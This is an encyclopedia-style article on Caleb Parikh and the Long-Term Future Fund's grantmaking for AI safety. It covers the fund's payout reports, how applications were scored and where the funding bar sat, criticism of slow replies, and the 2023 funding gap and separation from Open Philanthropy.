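# Caleb Parikh and the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for AI safety

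## Caleb Parikh, the Long-Term Future Fund and its payout reports

Caleb Parikh is a grantmaker who ran EA Funds, an organisation that collects donations and distributes them through four funds. He also led one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), until it closed in August 2026. The LTFF made small grants to people trying to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, mainly from artificial intelligence. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total.

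"EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. On the movement's online forum, where he writes as calebp, Parikh lists earlier work as a research assistant at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, and as a contractor at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where he worked on improving how people in the movement reason. He also lists work in community building and global health policy.

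### Alignment, longtermism and small grants

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The worry is that companies may build systems far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to do this reliably. AI safety is a wider term that also covers misuse and regulation.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority now. On Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page, the fund bases its case on the claims that most people who will ever exist will live in the future, and that new technologies such as advanced AI and engineered pathogens could ruin or prevent that future. Donors did not have to accept all of this. In the discussion under Parikh's August 2023 update on EA Funds, someone replying for the fund said that relatively few grants depended on philosophical longtermism, but that many depended on there being a real chance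 of a large AI or biological catastrophe within 20 to 100 years.

According to the same description, a serious difficulty is that donors can see whether researchers are making progress on their questions but have no robust way to tell whether that progress improves the long-term future. Giving to the LTFF therefore meant trusting its fund managers, who evaluated applications. Some donors had outside advice from Giving What We Can, whose *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund.

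The case for paying individuals rather than institutions was that alignment was a young field with few jobs, so people who wanted to try the work often had no employer. Thomas Larsen, a fund manager, explained his reasoning in one such case in the *April 2023* payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Joseph Bloom had asked for $50,000 to study the inner workings of a type of AI model. Larsen thought people generally got more done inside an organisation and encouraged Bloom to apply to several. But he also thought it likely that none would hire Bloom, in which case paying him to do the research alone seemed well worth it.

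Parikh wrote the appendix on how large such stipends should be. Fund managers commonly aimed for about 70% of what the person would earn for similar work in industry, especially if the person was new and unproven. He argued that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year at AI companies, and that a grant came without health insurance, an office or much security. The discount saved money and was meant to deter people motivated by pay. In the forum discussion of Long-Term Future Fund (2023), a reader asked why the fund used industry pay as its benchmark when most grantees were doing academic research. One answer was that professors are partly rewarded with prestige and tenure, which a fund cannot offer.

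The LTFF was a small funder. The largest in the field was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which also supplied about 45% of the LTFF's own money in 2022. The database of Good Ventures, the foundation that is Open Philanthropy's main backer, has a single entry of $16.6 million for alignment projects in April 2022, more than the LTFF paid out in all of 2022 and early 2023. The FTX Future Fund was another big source of funding until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. Manifund is more similar to the LTFF. It gives chosen experts a budget to hand out, and its *Where regrantors give* page lists 331 grants totaling $5.1 million.

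### How Parikh came to chair the fund

EA Funds began within CEA in 2017, separated from it in 2020 and, according to a spring 2026 EA Funds update, rejoined it in mid-2025. In 2019 and 2020 the LTFF held three application rounds a year and gave away about $1.35 million annually. Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with a form that anyone could fill in at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) recounted that this greatly increased the number of applications and grants. The fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million.

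Staffing did not keep up with the workload. Fund managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the LTFF alongside other jobs, and Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. Bergal thought this arrangement was structurally unsuited to the load, and she accepted a fair share of the blame for slow replies.

In August 2023 she announced that she would step down by the end of October. On 5 October the Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a full-time chair, who would report to Parikh as project lead of EA Funds. In an update for candidates on 21 November, the fund said that hiring was still unfinished. The fund's Manifund page, written during the search, describes it as "temporarily managed by Caleb Parikh".

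The search seems to have ended without an outside appointment. By June 2024 the fund had stopped considering new applications for the post. Its payout report from that month lists Parikh as "fund chair" among the authors but as "interim" chair further down. He most likely took over as interim chair around the end of October 2023 and stayed on. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager who wrote much of the fund's public material, had meanwhile joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on the LTFF.

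Loïc Watine became director of EA Funds in January 2026. That spring, EA Funds was again hiring full-time leadership for the LTFF. When the LTFF closed in August, EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund with a different team, and Parikh became an adviser to the new fund.

### Two payout reports

A payout report is a public account of the grants a fund made over a given period, with totals, acceptance rates and, for some grants, the evaluator's reasons. Parikh co-wrote two for the LTFF. The first is the report by Bergal and colleagues already mentioned, and the second is *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

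| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 11 months |
| Recommended | $13.0M | $6.29M |
| Paid out | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Accepted, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Accepted, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Paid out per month | $0.76M | $0.49M |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |

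A desk rejection is an application that a fund manager turns down at first sight, without a full evaluation. The monthly and average figures are simple divisions of the rows above them. (The heading of the first report has $12.6 million where its text has $12.16 million; the table follows the text.)

Monthly spending fell by more than a third between the two periods, while the average grant size barely changed. Because it was short of money, the fund made about 13 grants a month, down from about 20. Demand had not dropped; the second report's acceptance rate covers 825 applications, or 75 a month, compared with an average of 69 a month in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Applicants' chances of getting a grant roughly halved because the fund had raised its funding bar, the score an application needed to exceed.

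Individual grants also varied widely around these averages. In the second period, the smallest listed grant was $500 for a student's laptop, and the largest was $275,000 for a platform for studying how language models work internally.

### Where the money went

Neither report breaks its grants down by cause, so the shares given here come from sorting the published entries by their short descriptions. They are approximate because some entries are borderline. In the first report, about 73% of the listed grants and 77% of the listed money went to work on AI. In the second, the shares were about 81% and 88%. Most of the rest went to biosecurity, forecasting and meetups for people interested in rationality.

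Most of the AI money went to technical research. When a forum reader asked why policy received so little, someone replying on the fund's behalf gave the "boring answer" that few people applied. Policy already had many good organisations that could take on junior staff, so fewer people needed a grant to work alone.

Parikh wrote up four grants in the first report. The biggest was $316,000 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs junior alignment researchers with established ones. He took over the write-up from Bergal, who had evaluated the application. He argued that very few openings existed for newcomers when the programme began, and that it had far more qualified applicants than places. He saw one drawback compared with an internship, which was that participants had fewer natural routes into a managed job afterwards, and many came back to the LTFF for money to continue independently.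 The second report is consistent with this, since more than a dozen of its grants are for work begun at the programme or continuing from it.

He was more torn about $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan, run by the AI safety company Conjecture with the Japanese firm Araya. Around 40 people were to attend, half of them Japanese AI researchers, many of them senior. Parikh liked the idea because almost nobody had tried to interest strong research communities in Asia in AI safety. But he had concerns about Conjecture's leadership and did not want to add to its influence. He also noted that any organisation with flexible funds can ask a funder to pay for its most attractive project, which it might have run anyway, and spend the money this frees on something the funder would like less. Parikh approved the grant even after these concerns led him to treat it as about a quarter as cost-effective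 as it would otherwise have been, though he did not claim that this discount was reliable.

The second report covers results in more detail. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a $1,500 grant for Joshua Clymer to rent computing power for his first technical safety project. He wanted to know whether a model trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones, where a non-expert cannot check the answer. The fund managers liked the grant because it was cheap and addressed an obvious difficulty. Clymer published a paper and a benchmark, and found that instruction-following largely did not carry over to the hard tasks. The models he tested, which score other models' answers, tended to favour replies that resembled ordinary internet text.

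A larger grant went to Logan Smith, who had received $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith and his collaborators, one of whom the LTFF also paid, used a method called sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret. The AI company Anthropic later published similar work to much excitement. Zhang counted this line of research among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed about the work by Smith and his collaborators, arguing that only Anthropic's results were solid enough to build on. Zhang published the objection and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it. Even a visible success like this grant is hard to score, because its value depends on what Anthropic would have found without it.

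### What the reports leave out

In the first period, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report on them. Their grants came to $1.41 million, or about 12% of the money. In the second period, 13 grantees with about $530,000 asked to be left out of the report, and another 25 with about $790,000 appear without their names. Together, these two groups received roughly a quarter of what the fund paid out in those eleven months.

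Bergal had ended mandatory public reporting because she thought it deterred good applicants, and she still defended the change when she left. Zhang had grown less comfortable with it. The change was originally meant to protect people who had sensitive personal reasons for anonymity or whose research would be dangerous to publicise. Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity just because a public funding source can be a nuisance, though at least one other fund manager disagreed with these doubts.

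Written reasons are even scarcer. Fifteen of the 327 grants in the first report have a longer write-up, as do seven of the 141 in the second. Zhang warned that these seven were probably unrepresentative of the average grant. Even the longer write-ups do not consistently follow up on results. When Parikh wrote up the Japan workshop, for instance, he had not yet reviewed its outcome. On results, he said only that Conjecture had sent him a retrospective and told him some Japanese attendees were thinking of starting an alignment organisation.

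The fund stopped publishing detailed reports after the one covering 2021 because Bergal judged that her overstretched fund managers should spend their time on applications. In October 2022 Parikh announced a public grants database to fill the gap, and in notes to the announcement EA Funds proposed adding short pieces on a few grants each month. Together, these were meant to provide most of the value of the old reports with much less work. EA Funds' *Grants Database* now lists 1,591 grants from all its funds between 2017 and 2025, and anyone can download it. It is the better source for who received how much, but it does not replace the evaluators' reasoning or show what came of the grants.

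It is also the main public source for the LTFF after March 2024. Parikh's list of forum posts, which runs to April 2025, has no later payout report for the fund, only a discussion of borderline applications and notices for a grant round in early 2025. The totals allow a rough estimate of later spending. Subtracting the two reports from the lifetime figures leaves about 350 grants and $17.5 million for the years before 2022 and after March 2024 combined. EA Forum's *Long-Term Future Fund* entry puts the fund's grants at just over $8.9 million by August 2022. If that figure is sound, at least about $8.5 million went out after March 2024, or around $0.3 million a month. The true amount could be higher, because the $8.9 million may include some 2022 grants, or lower, because that figure may already have been out of date.

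## How applications were scored and what extra donations would buy

Each application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) went to one fund manager, called its principal investigator, who weighed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers could add their own scores, and the application passed if the average exceeded the funding bar. Zhang and Parikh described this system in the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023).

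A score of zero was supposed to mean that the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score that the project would do harm even if it cost nothing. Fund managers did not all use low scores this way. In the discussion under the post, one said they usually gave a low positive score to projects they mildly suspected of being harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such projects a negative score and offered to withdraw it if others felt strongly. Two managers with the same doubt could therefore lower an application's average score by different amounts.

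When scoring applications, fund managers generally tried to judge how likely each one was to reach the bar. The scores were not estimates of how much good each dollar would do, and managers took less care over the exact number when it was obvious whether an application would reach the bar. The difference between 2.4 and 2.6 was meant to matter, but the difference between 4 and 4.5 might mean very little.

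The number of people who scored an application varied. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Zhang (listed as "Linch") said that two or three people usually evaluated each application. Daniel Eth, another fund manager, said the number tended to be higher for borderline or high-stakes cases. Oliver Habryka, also a fund manager, said that one manager evaluated the vast majority of grants at that time and the chair then did a sanity check. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* also describes this as the default. The accounts are compatible if Zhang was counting the chair, but then the "average" was often one person's score, which a second person checked for mistakes.

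Zhang and colleagues describe an application that did go to a contested vote. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people new to AI safety, received $99,330. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two others studied it in detail and were not convinced it met the bar for funding. Some fund managers worried that the group was spread thinly over about 15 projects, and that weak websites might give newcomers a poor first impression of the field. The fund's general policy was to lean towards approving a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because it expected to find more big successes by following one person's strong enthusiasm than by following mild agreement.

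Averaging has some of this effect anyway. For example, hypothetical scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0, which would have cleared the bar in August 2023, while three scores of 2.8 would have failed.

Approved grants still had to pass legal checks. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a sister fund that shared managers and a scoring system with the LTFF, says in *Our grantmaking process* that almost all its approved applications pass this stage. If the LTFF's experience was similar, the score effectively decided whether an application was funded.

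### How the funding bar moved

The bar was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. An application that averaged 2.7 would have passed easily under the first bar and narrowly under the second, but failed under the third.

The first increase followed a fall in the total money available for this kind of work, and the later ones followed from the LTFF's own shortage of cash. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the first increase would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022, assuming that fund managers had scored consistently over time. In mid-2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar until it knew how much it could raise.

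Zhang and colleagues reported in June 2024 that the bar had peaked around September 2023 and had since fallen back to about its early-2023 level. The application that scored 2.7 would probably have passed again.

### Five levels of funding

Zhang and Parikh pointed out that an extra donation pays for marginal grants, the ones closest to the funding bar. They tried to show what these grants looked like to donors, who may assume that they are paying for a charity's average work, or even its best.

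Parikh ranked all applications from the previous six months by average score. He added up their costs from the top of the list down and grouped the applications by the total budget needed to reach them. He and Zhang picked some at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended these into fictional grants that would not identify anyone. The table gives some of the AI examples. Each row lists only projects that the fund probably could not have afforded with the budget in the row above.

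| Raised over six months | Matching bar | Fictional grants added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science PhD graduate to look for new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1M | above 2.9 | Four months' stipend for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500); a year's stipend for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of studying models' inner workings ($120,000) |
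| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year's grant to move into the theory of goal-directed agents, for a PhD graduate whose earlier funded training had produced no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10M | below 2.0 | Travel for a PhD student to present an alignment paper that fund managers do not consider particularly impactful ($2,000) |

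The $1M level was roughly what the fund would have had from its reserves and existing promises, and $5M was its target. The bar of 2.9 fell between those two levels. With $1.2M, the fund would have covered the first two levels and about $200,000 of the third. The $100,000 level was mostly a thought experiment, since Zhang and Parikh expected many fund managers to quit if that were all they had to give away.

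Going down the table, the evidence for the person or the work mostly gets weaker, while the cost of the projects shows no steady trend. Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as someone at or just out of a leading university who wants to do independent research. A mentor may be excited about the project, but the fund managers are not. The applicant has perhaps joined a reading group and shows above-average but not exceptional competence. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would fall a little below the 2.5 bar and just above the old bar of 2.0. A stronger track record would help, and signs of dishonesty or reckless behaviour would count against the applicant.

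Zhang and Parikh acknowledged that scores were imprecise away from the bar, which makes the top and bottom levels the least reliable. They also acknowledged that the short descriptions left out most of what the fund knew about each applicant, although an applicant's fit with the project strongly affected the decision. They assumed that extra money would not attract better applications, which may have made the higher levels look worse than they would have been. Habryka's remark suggests that if most applications had one main evaluator, the ranking also partly reflected how generous each evaluator was.

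A reader pointed out that the random draw gave every application in a group the same chance, although the fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. More of a donor's money goes into the large grants, so the draw should have favoured them in proportion to their size. The fund accepted the point in a reply.

### Ten near-misses

By November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had a better idea of how much it could spend each month. Parikh replaced the five levels with a list of ten fictional applications, which illustrated the kind the fund had narrowly turned down. He based each on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months. Nine were about AI, and the other proposed a $25,000 study of how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere.

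One applicant was a software engineer with seven years' experience who wanted $50,000, half his previous salary, to spend six months moving into technical AI safety. Another wanted $50,000 to study how language models handle knowledge and to build lie detectors for them. The fund had already given this person a smaller grant, which had gone fairly well, but the results were not among the best 5% from the previous year's grantees. A British researcher at a Washington think tank needed $10,000, mainly for an immigration lawyer, because most national security jobs in the US government require a green card. The largest request was $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research in an expensive city.

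The ten together came to $467,000. Open Philanthropy was then adding $2 to every $1 that others gave, so about $156,000 in donations would have paid for them all.

Parikh told readers to consider giving more to the LTFF if the projects on the list looked better than the next best use of their money, and less if they did not. This was unusually frank for a fundraising post, but the comparison was hard to make. Parikh acknowledged that he did not have a great sense of which projects established organisations were narrowly dropping for lack of money. He was seriously considering spending part of the next four months finding out, to decide whether the LTFF should fund larger organisations instead. He thought larger organisations would take much less work to evaluate per dollar.

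One reader asked whether the fund ever offered applicants less than they requested. If an applicant accepted 80% of the requested salary, the same work would be 25% more cost-effective, which might be enough to bring a marginal application above the funding bar. The fund replied that it did this fairly regularly, but that applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive.

Parikh also worried that the list would put good people off applying, but decided that openness was worth the risk. A commenter suggested showing grants just above the bar instead. According to the reply, those looked much the same, because quality did not drop sharply around the bar, although it had in the past. The next projects in line for funding would therefore have been nearly as good as the last ones funded, and the decision between two closely ranked applications may have come down to small differences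 in judgement.

The list was soon out of date, because by June 2024 the funding bar had fallen enough that Zhang advised donors to treat its projects as ones the fund would now narrowly accept.

### What had changed by November 2024

Zhang posted another list for the Long-Term Future Fund in November 2024, with nine fictional grants from the previous six months. Seven were on AI and two on biosecurity. They ranged from $6,000 for weekend work on making language models easier to interpret to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave. The average was about $63,000, up from $47,000 a year earlier. Open Philanthropy's matching money had run out, so an extra dollar from a donor bought one dollar of grants instead of three.

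The 2024 applicants also look more established. The 2023 list included people who wanted to retrain or explore a new career, while the 2024 list includes an expert in international law finishing a book on AI governance and a biosecurity specialist whose proposals had already influenced industry standards. At least four of the 2023 projects involved interpreting the inner workings of models, compared with one clear case in 2024. This fits with an announcement by Zhang and colleagues, made between the two lists, that the LTFF had become stricter about one branch of this research because other funders had become more interested in it. But the lists are too small, and the selection too informal, to show that marginal applications had improved overall.

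The 2024 list was also harder to use because it mixed applications the fund had narrowly accepted with ones it had narrowly rejected, without labeling them. A reader asked which were which, and whether the rejected applicants would have passed if they had requested 10–25% less.

### Slow replies

Applicants complained more about the wait than about the scoring. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median response time was 29 days. In August 2023, Bergal said the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, but warned that this figure was very unstable. The two numbers cover different periods, but a mean so far above the median suggests that a minority of applicants waited much longer than the rest. The fund promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, or 56 days.

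Bergal traced the problem to the fund's growth from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, and thought that accepting applications at any time had made it worse. Fund managers had been able to plan for a few busy weeks under the old rounds, but now had to work steady hours and track a separate deadline for each applicant. The chair assigned applications, followed up on deadlines and checked other people's evaluations, especially those by new fund managers. Bergal wrote that the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

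The shortage of money added to the delays. Zhang said the fund was holding applications that would have passed under the old bar, in case more donations arrived, and was trying to find other funders for some of them. Eth thought the higher bar also made fund managers deliberate more, because they were choosing between better projects.

Ryan Carey, a forum commenter, called the situation a severe malfunction. He pointed out that the two-month average presumably included many easy decisions, and that the fund was missing its own deadline. He understood that some applicants had to send several emails and wait weeks past that deadline. Carey accepted that the LTFF should probably get some money for the time being. But he thought that if it could not "get it together on a basic level", donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

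Zhang called this "very fair", apologised for the out-of-date promise on the website and suggested that donors who cared about speed might consider Manifund. Parikh disagreed, saying that he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, which also fund work in this area, and that he did not see how Carey could know that the LTFF was slower than average. It had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months with mostly part-time staff, while dealing with the FTX collapse. Parikh agreed that the delays mattered and that applicants needed more accurate estimates, but he doubted that better estimates would have raised the fund's impact by more than 10%.

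Carey replied that the fund was failing to meet its own standard, which he considered reasonable for such a lean organisation. Habryka thought it unfair to judge the LTFF after a rise in volume that he said was fivefold over one or two years. The application counts in Bergal and colleagues' report show a smaller rise, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Another commenter, Rebecca, added that the fund should have adapted to a surge lasting that long. Abraham Rowe, who had done a lot of fundraising for non-profits, was closer to Parikh's view. He guessed that replying in two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders, and that three to six months was typical.

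Parikh and Zhang discussed the criticism and decided they disagreed about what "basic level" meant. Zhang said that Parikh was comparing the LTFF with its peers, while Zhang was thinking of how often things had felt out of control when working as a fund manager. Parikh's comparison is plausible, but he had little data on other funders' workloads, and some of what he knew was confidential. The comparison also does not answer Carey's strongest point. Someone deciding whether to turn down a job needs to know when this fund will reply, and an eight-week promise that the fund often could not keep is worse than an honest estimate of three months.

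Giving What We Can similarly concluded in its 2023 evaluation that the LTFF had good applicants and a good basic process for choosing between them, but needed to reply faster and record its reasons better. It blamed both problems mainly on the fund's difficulty in keeping up with applications.

Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, thought the lack of time had also affected who got money. She wrote that fund managers relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, which favoured applicants they already knew. She wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal had found that weaker evaluators created more work for her, because she could not tell whether to trust their summaries and felt she had to read the full application herself. She suggested instead that the fund return to fixed rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, especially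 a chair, within a few months.

The LTFF was still accepting applications on a rolling basis when it closed in 2026. EA Funds kept rolling applications for the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and named quick, reliable replies as a top priority. This time, it declined to publish a target response time until it was confident of meeting one.

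## The 2023 funding gap and the separation from Open Philanthropy

The LTFF ran short of money in mid-2023, as it was separating from Open Philanthropy. Parikh announced the separation on 2 August in an update for EA Funds. Over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and part of its grants budget. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, by Zhang and Parikh (posting as Linch and calebp, 2023), puts Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's 2022 funding at 40%, while Bergal and colleagues' payout report puts it at 45%. The share was 84% for the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism community.

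The two organisations also shared staff. Bergal had worked at Open Philanthropy since April 2021, for almost all of her time as the LTFF's chair. Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, had joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds, and regularly met Parikh to advise him.

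Parikh pointed out that most of the LTFF's money came from other donors and that Open Philanthropy attached few conditions to its grants. Even so, he recalled several conversations in which fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he or its own grantmaker thought necessary. Kagan, the former fund manager, wrote in the discussion under *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that busy fund managers were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of ambitious new organisations.

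Open Philanthropy's staff approached Parikh earlier in 2023 with proposals for separating. According to Parikh, both sides had become more excited about an independent grantmaker after the FTX Future Fund shut down. He hoped that small projects would depend less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds could also support work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising, and a mistake by either organisation would do less harm to the other. Linch and calebp expected the LTFF's views to stay much the same, but thought it would be a bit less likely to share Open Philanthropy's errors.

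Daniel stepped down on the day of the announcement, and Bergal was to follow in October. Parikh said EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone again chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, but he did not firmly commit to this. Eth noted that the plan still allowed Open Philanthropy employees to serve as ordinary fund managers. Parikh also arranged to meet another board member instead of Zabel.

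The biggest change was that Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with donation matching, adding $2 for every $1 that others gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million per fund. It excluded gifts from very large funders because Zabel thought matching them might just make EA Funds more dependent on existing major donors.

If donors used the whole match, Open Philanthropy would give the LTFF more in six months than it had in all of 2022, when it provided about $3.0 million, or 40% of the fund's $7.4 million in donations. But the money now depended on fundraising, which EA Funds had neglected. Parikh estimated that EA Funds spent roughly 100 times as long evaluating and prioritising grants as raising money. He was also not yet sure who would pay the operating costs, about $700,000 a year.

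### The size of the gap

Parikh's target was $1 million a month, which he was confident the LTFF could spend on projects above its funding bar. At the recent rate of donations, the fund would receive about $120,000 a month, or $360,000 with matching, leaving a shortfall of $640,000. Because matching tripled each donation, another $213,000 a month in donations would cover the shortfall, or about $1.3 million over six months.

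This calculation left out the limit on matching. Donations of $333,000 a month would total $2.0 million over six months and require $4.0 million from Open Philanthropy, $500,000 more than it had offered. The match would run out once donors had given $1.75 million. To reach $6 million, they would have to give $2.5 million in total, about $1.8 million more than Parikh expected rather than $1.3 million more.

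Linch and calebp allowed for the limit in their appeal on 29 August. They also added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of operating costs.

| Over six months | Parikh, 2 August | Linch and calebp, 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Spending target | $6.0M | $6.2M |
| Expected donations | $0.72M | $0.7M |
| Expected income with matching | $2.16M | $2.1M |
| Shortfall | $3.84M | $4.1M |
| Extra donations needed | $1.27M | $2.0M |
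| Total matching required | $4.0M | $3.5M |

Under the second plan, the first $1.05 million of extra donations would use up the rest of the match and the remaining $0.95 million would be unmatched.

Both versions depend on a spending target that was less certain than the arithmetic. The target came from the funding bar that Bergal set after November 2022 by looking at funding gaps across the field. The LTFF did spend about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, but its monthly average over the 16 months to April was closer to $0.76 million. The LTFF's post on marginal grants, also from August, gave a six-month target of $5 million.

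Two fund managers suggested smaller sums. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including matching, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many people finishing the SERI MATS programme needed money quickly to continue their research. But he was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2 million. Lawrence Chan, who had recently joined the fund, said it could use an extra $2–3 million. If both meant totals after matching, they were confident about roughly half to three-quarters of the $4.1 million gap.

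One forum commenter doubted that the LTFF was short of money, since its public figures showed about $2 million in the bank. Someone replying for the fund said the balance was about $1.8 million but included money already promised to grantees. The fund was also still giving out more each month than it received. The commenter found this explanation convincing. It is also consistent with Bergal and colleagues' report, which put reserves at just under $1 million on 3 July. If the two figures are comparable, about $0.8 million of the balance was already committed, and the rest would have lasted a month at the target rate. Still, neither version of the calculation subtracted these reserves from the shortfall.

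### What a matched dollar was worth

Matching triples the money the LTFF receives from a donation, but it doesn't necessarily triple the donation's value to the donor. Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the matching money on other longtermist grants, so a donor who cares about the whole field should subtract the value of those grants. In its August post, the LTFF told readers to give elsewhere if they knew of an option one to three times as good as its marginal grants, depending on how they viewed Open Philanthropy's marginal spending.

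The fund's posts do not give a formula, but this range follows from a short calculation. Let L be the value of a dollar at the LTFF and P its value in Open Philanthropy's next best use. A $1 donation adds $3 to the LTFF and takes $2 from Open Philanthropy's other grants, so:

**value of a matched dollar = 3L − 2P**

If the two uses are equally good, the result is L, and the match makes no difference. If Open Philanthropy's alternative is worthless, the result is 3L. In the discussion under Linch and calebp's appeal, Zhang calculated that a matched dollar is worth 1.2 unmatched ones if P is 90% of L, and 2.8 if P is 10% of L. A donor who thinks Open Philanthropy's alternative is better than the LTFF would get a figure below one, and at P = 1.5L the donation would have no net value.

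Parikh said he did not have a great sense of what else Open Philanthropy would do with the money. He saw its past grants and its offer to match donations as some evidence that it considered the LTFF the better use. Zhang replied that the size of the difference was what mattered. In Linch and colleagues' September question-and-answer session, Zhang thought the LTFF's marginal grants had become noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's because the shortage had forced the LTFF to be more selective. But Zhang expected the two to be roughly equal again by October if fundraising went well. A successful appeal would therefore bring the value of a matched dollar closer to that of an unmatched one.

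The formula also assumes that a donation attracts matching money that Open Philanthropy would not otherwise pay. If other donors were going to use up the $3.5 million anyway, an extra gift would only make the match run out sooner, so the gift would be worth L.

The old fixed grants had created a different problem. Linch and calebp explained that if a donor gave the LTFF an extra dollar, Open Philanthropy could respond by giving it a dollar less and spending that dollar on its other projects. The donation would then in effect have funded those projects and been worth P.

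### Money now or money later

A forum reader asked how much more useful a donation would be now than in a few weeks or months. Parikh guessed that $100 now was about as useful to the fund as $140 in three months, or something like $350 in six months, after matching had ended. He warned that these numbers were mostly a gut impression.

Matching accounts for most of the six-month figure. It turned $100 given immediately into $300, and $350 is only 17% more. The three-month figure falls within the matching period, so it compares $300 now with $420 later, a difference of 40%. These guesses imply that a dollar of grant money would be more valuable in six months than in three. This could be true if December donations briefly left the fund with plenty of money, and Parikh did expect more donations around then. But he probably had not worked the numbers out that carefully.

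Tyler Maule, another reader, thought a 40% premium over three months was implausible. He put it at 160% a year, and with compounding it would be 284%. At that rate, he argued, someone would surely act differently, for example by taking out a loan or bringing forward regular donations. He also wanted to hear from a grantee who would prefer $10,000 now to $14,000 in three months.

Parikh conceded his figure might be a bit high, but he did not think it was crazy. The fund had unusually good applications and unusually little money, and he expected to hear from some large donors later in the year. Eth replied that alerting donors, as the fund was doing, was the first step towards getting someone to act differently. He added that more money would mostly pay for more grants rather than larger ones, so an individual grantee's preferences did not settle the question.

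Maule then suggested paying half of each grant immediately and deciding on the rest in three months. Defenders of the fund's approach replied that researchers on such short grants would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and that some would leave for universities or companies. The counterargument was that supporting 14 researchers this way, though awkward, still seemed better than supporting 10 with full payment upfront.

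Maule also offered to donate to the LTFF immediately if EA Funds gave 120% of the amount to its Animal Welfare Fund in December. Zhang welcomed the idea but wanted to wait until about 20 September to see whether the LTFF still needed the money and whether anyone would accept a premium of less than 20%.

The offer is good evidence against Parikh's three-month estimate. If money was losing value that fast, EA Funds should have been eager to borrow it at half the price. Zhang was also unsure about Parikh's numbers, and said the practical comparison was between money the fund could plan around and money a donor might give later without notice. A large discount makes sense for an unannounced future donation but not for a firm promise, because the fund could borrow against the promise. Parikh's 40% may have been reasonable for a few weeks while urgent applications were waiting, but it is hard to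 defend for three months.

### Why Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap

Michael St. Jules, a commenter, suggested a less flattering explanation for the match, comparing it to the large final grant Open Philanthropy had made when it spun off its criminal justice work. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) recounted that Open Philanthropy had needed to raise its bar for longtermist grants, partly because of falling markets. St. Jules noted that about half of its previous longtermist grants would have failed the new bar, and thought the LTFF might fail it too. Even if the LTFF passed, Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose grants itself, and would have more time to do so once Bergal and Daniel left EA Funds.

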